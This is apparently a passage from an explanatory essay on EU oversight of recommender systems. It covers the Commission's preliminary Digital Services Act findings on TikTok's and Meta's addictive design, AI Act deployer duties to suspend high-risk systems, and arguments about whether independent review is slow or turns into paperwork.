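Of the people and bodies in the table, only the Commission can overrule the company. It can order a platform to comply and fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover. These powers could in effect become a right to refuse an objective, but the Commission uses them after the objective has been in place for years.

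### What the Commission asked TikTok and Meta to change

The European Commission began with TikTok. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on February 6, objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok could easily measure both, and an engagement metric may record them as successes.

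On July 10 the European Commission made similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimizing formats such as reels could lead to excessive use. The Commission also found that the time-management tools were easy to dismiss and did not meaningfully reduce use, even where Meta had turned them on by default for teenagers. If the Commission is right, turning the break reminder on by default solved less than Mosseri suggested in court in August.

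The Commission asked both companies for much the same changes. It suggested that they disable infinite scroll, by default at Meta and "over time" at TikTok, and introduce effective screen breaks. It also wanted Meta to disable autoplay by default. It said TikTok should adapt its recommender and Meta should make its own "less engagement-oriented".

This last request is unusual because it concerns the objective itself. The Commission wants a different recommender for everyone, while the US judgment against Meta limits teenagers' time by default but changes the feed only for families who ask. However, the Commission did not say how much less engagement-oriented the system should be, and a small change might meet the request without affecting what people see. In the invented feed with the parking quarrel and the bicycle guide, cutting the weight on comments from 10 to 6 would make the feed less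 engagement-oriented but leave the quarrel at the top.

A third set of findings, on November 6, covered TikTok's For You feed and what the Commission calls *rabbit holes*. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. This is harmless for cooking videos but can be dangerous for videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that the proposed remedies would change how the algorithm prioritizes recommendations.

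TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). It called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

All these findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing before it decides, and the Commission had apparently not announced a final decision on addictive design at either company by early December 2026. A final decision could bring a large fine. Stokel-Walker notes that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, and a fine of 6 percent of that would be about $11 billion.

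### When a company must suspend an AI system

The EU's AI Act classes AI used for sensitive purposes, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy, as high-risk, so it could apply to a lending model like the invented one. It calls a company that uses such a system a *deployer*. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system, and to inform its provider and the authorities, if the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The company still decides which employee makes that judgment. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the system's legal provider, with the heavier duties of a developer, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of an ordinary one so that it becomes high-risk, as a bank would by using a general chatbot to score loan applicants. The Act as adopted in 2024 set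 August 2, 2026 as the start of most of these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, so the dates in the original text may have changed.

### Does independent review make corrections slower?

Review takes time, and a harmful objective stays in use in the meantime. The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and took almost 26 months to reach preliminary findings. A German campaign group complains in the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that the November findings were already the fifth against TikTok and that none had yet led to far-reaching consequences for the company.

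Some of this delay is hard to avoid. A company facing a fine of billions needs a chance to see and answer the evidence. Even with a settlement, the US states took 34 months to go from lawsuit to judgment against Meta. The campaign group argues that the Commission could already step in, and Article 70 of the Digital Services Act does allow temporary orders in urgent cases where users risk serious damage. The Commission would still need strong early evidence, and having to withdraw one order would make the next harder to defend.

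Reviewers inside a company who can only refuse changes protect whatever objective is already in place, as Facebook's public policy staff did. The 2011 bank guidance avoided this problem by letting control staff restrict a model in use while others worked on a replacement. In the lending example, the bank could restrict the model in a day, even though the new target took three months. OpenAI's rollback was also much faster than its retraining.

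An operator could therefore let reviewers restrict or roll back a live system quickly and reserve the slow review for new objectives. But some alarms will be false, and a reviewer who wrongly stopped the lending model would make 900 applicants a month wait for a loan officer. The operator could limit such delays by having each restriction end at a deadline unless the committee renewed it.

The objection also holds only if companies correct themselves quickly when left alone. Facebook was slow to correct the angry-face weight even though no independent reviewer was involved. Someone with the authority to decide might have shortened the internal disagreement.

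### Does it turn into paperwork?

Better evidence for this objection comes from Isola (2026), *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, which examined the risk assessment that TikTok published for 2025. TikTok acknowledged that watching many similar videos can harm people even when each video follows its rules. It then gave one set of ratings to a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also included extended use and social comparison. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, so readers cannot tell whether rabbit holes in particular had become better or worse.

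TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that avoid showing a run of similar videos on sensitive themes. Isola points out that TikTok did not say how much repetition it tolerates. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking rules on subjects such as suicide. But the safeguard deals with videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether someone still sees several sad videos in a row. TikTok also counted how many people used its well-being tools, without showing that the tools helped. Instagram's 90 percent figure for its break reminder had a similar weakness.

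Meta's reports have a different weakness. On December 3, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in its first four annual assessments, but that the risk remained largely unchanged throughout. If that finding stands, Meta did too little about a risk it had documented every year.

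Written reports can still be useful to someone with the power to act on them. The Commission relied partly on the companies' own risk assessments and internal documents in its cases on addictive design. When a company has to describe its safeguards in writing, the regulator can check its claims, and a company that describes the same unsolved problem in four reports will find it hard to explain why it hasn't fixed it. Without these documents, the Commission would have had to rely more on leaks, as the US Senate did with Facebook.

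Reviewers can also ask for a measure of the harm instead of a list of precautions. TikTok could report how many people who watch one video about self-harm see five more within an hour, before and after it adjusts its safeguard. This would be much closer to the effective reduction in risk that the law requires. The measure could also drift, for instance if the company learned to space the videos 70 minutes apart, so the auditor would need to be able to change it.

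Critics disagree about what should come next. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) calls for clear, binding design rules instead of quick fixes. Such rules would make it harder for companies to satisfy the Commission with a report, though a detailed rule about today's feeds could soon be out of date. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), a legal commentary on the Meta findings, argues that their legal basis is contestable and that they are better understood as strategic and symbolic. That criticism applies most strongly to the demand for a less engagement-oriented recommender. The Act clearly allows a platform to adapt its recommender as a safeguard, but is less clear about when the Commission can insist on that safeguard over another, and TikTok has promised to fight.
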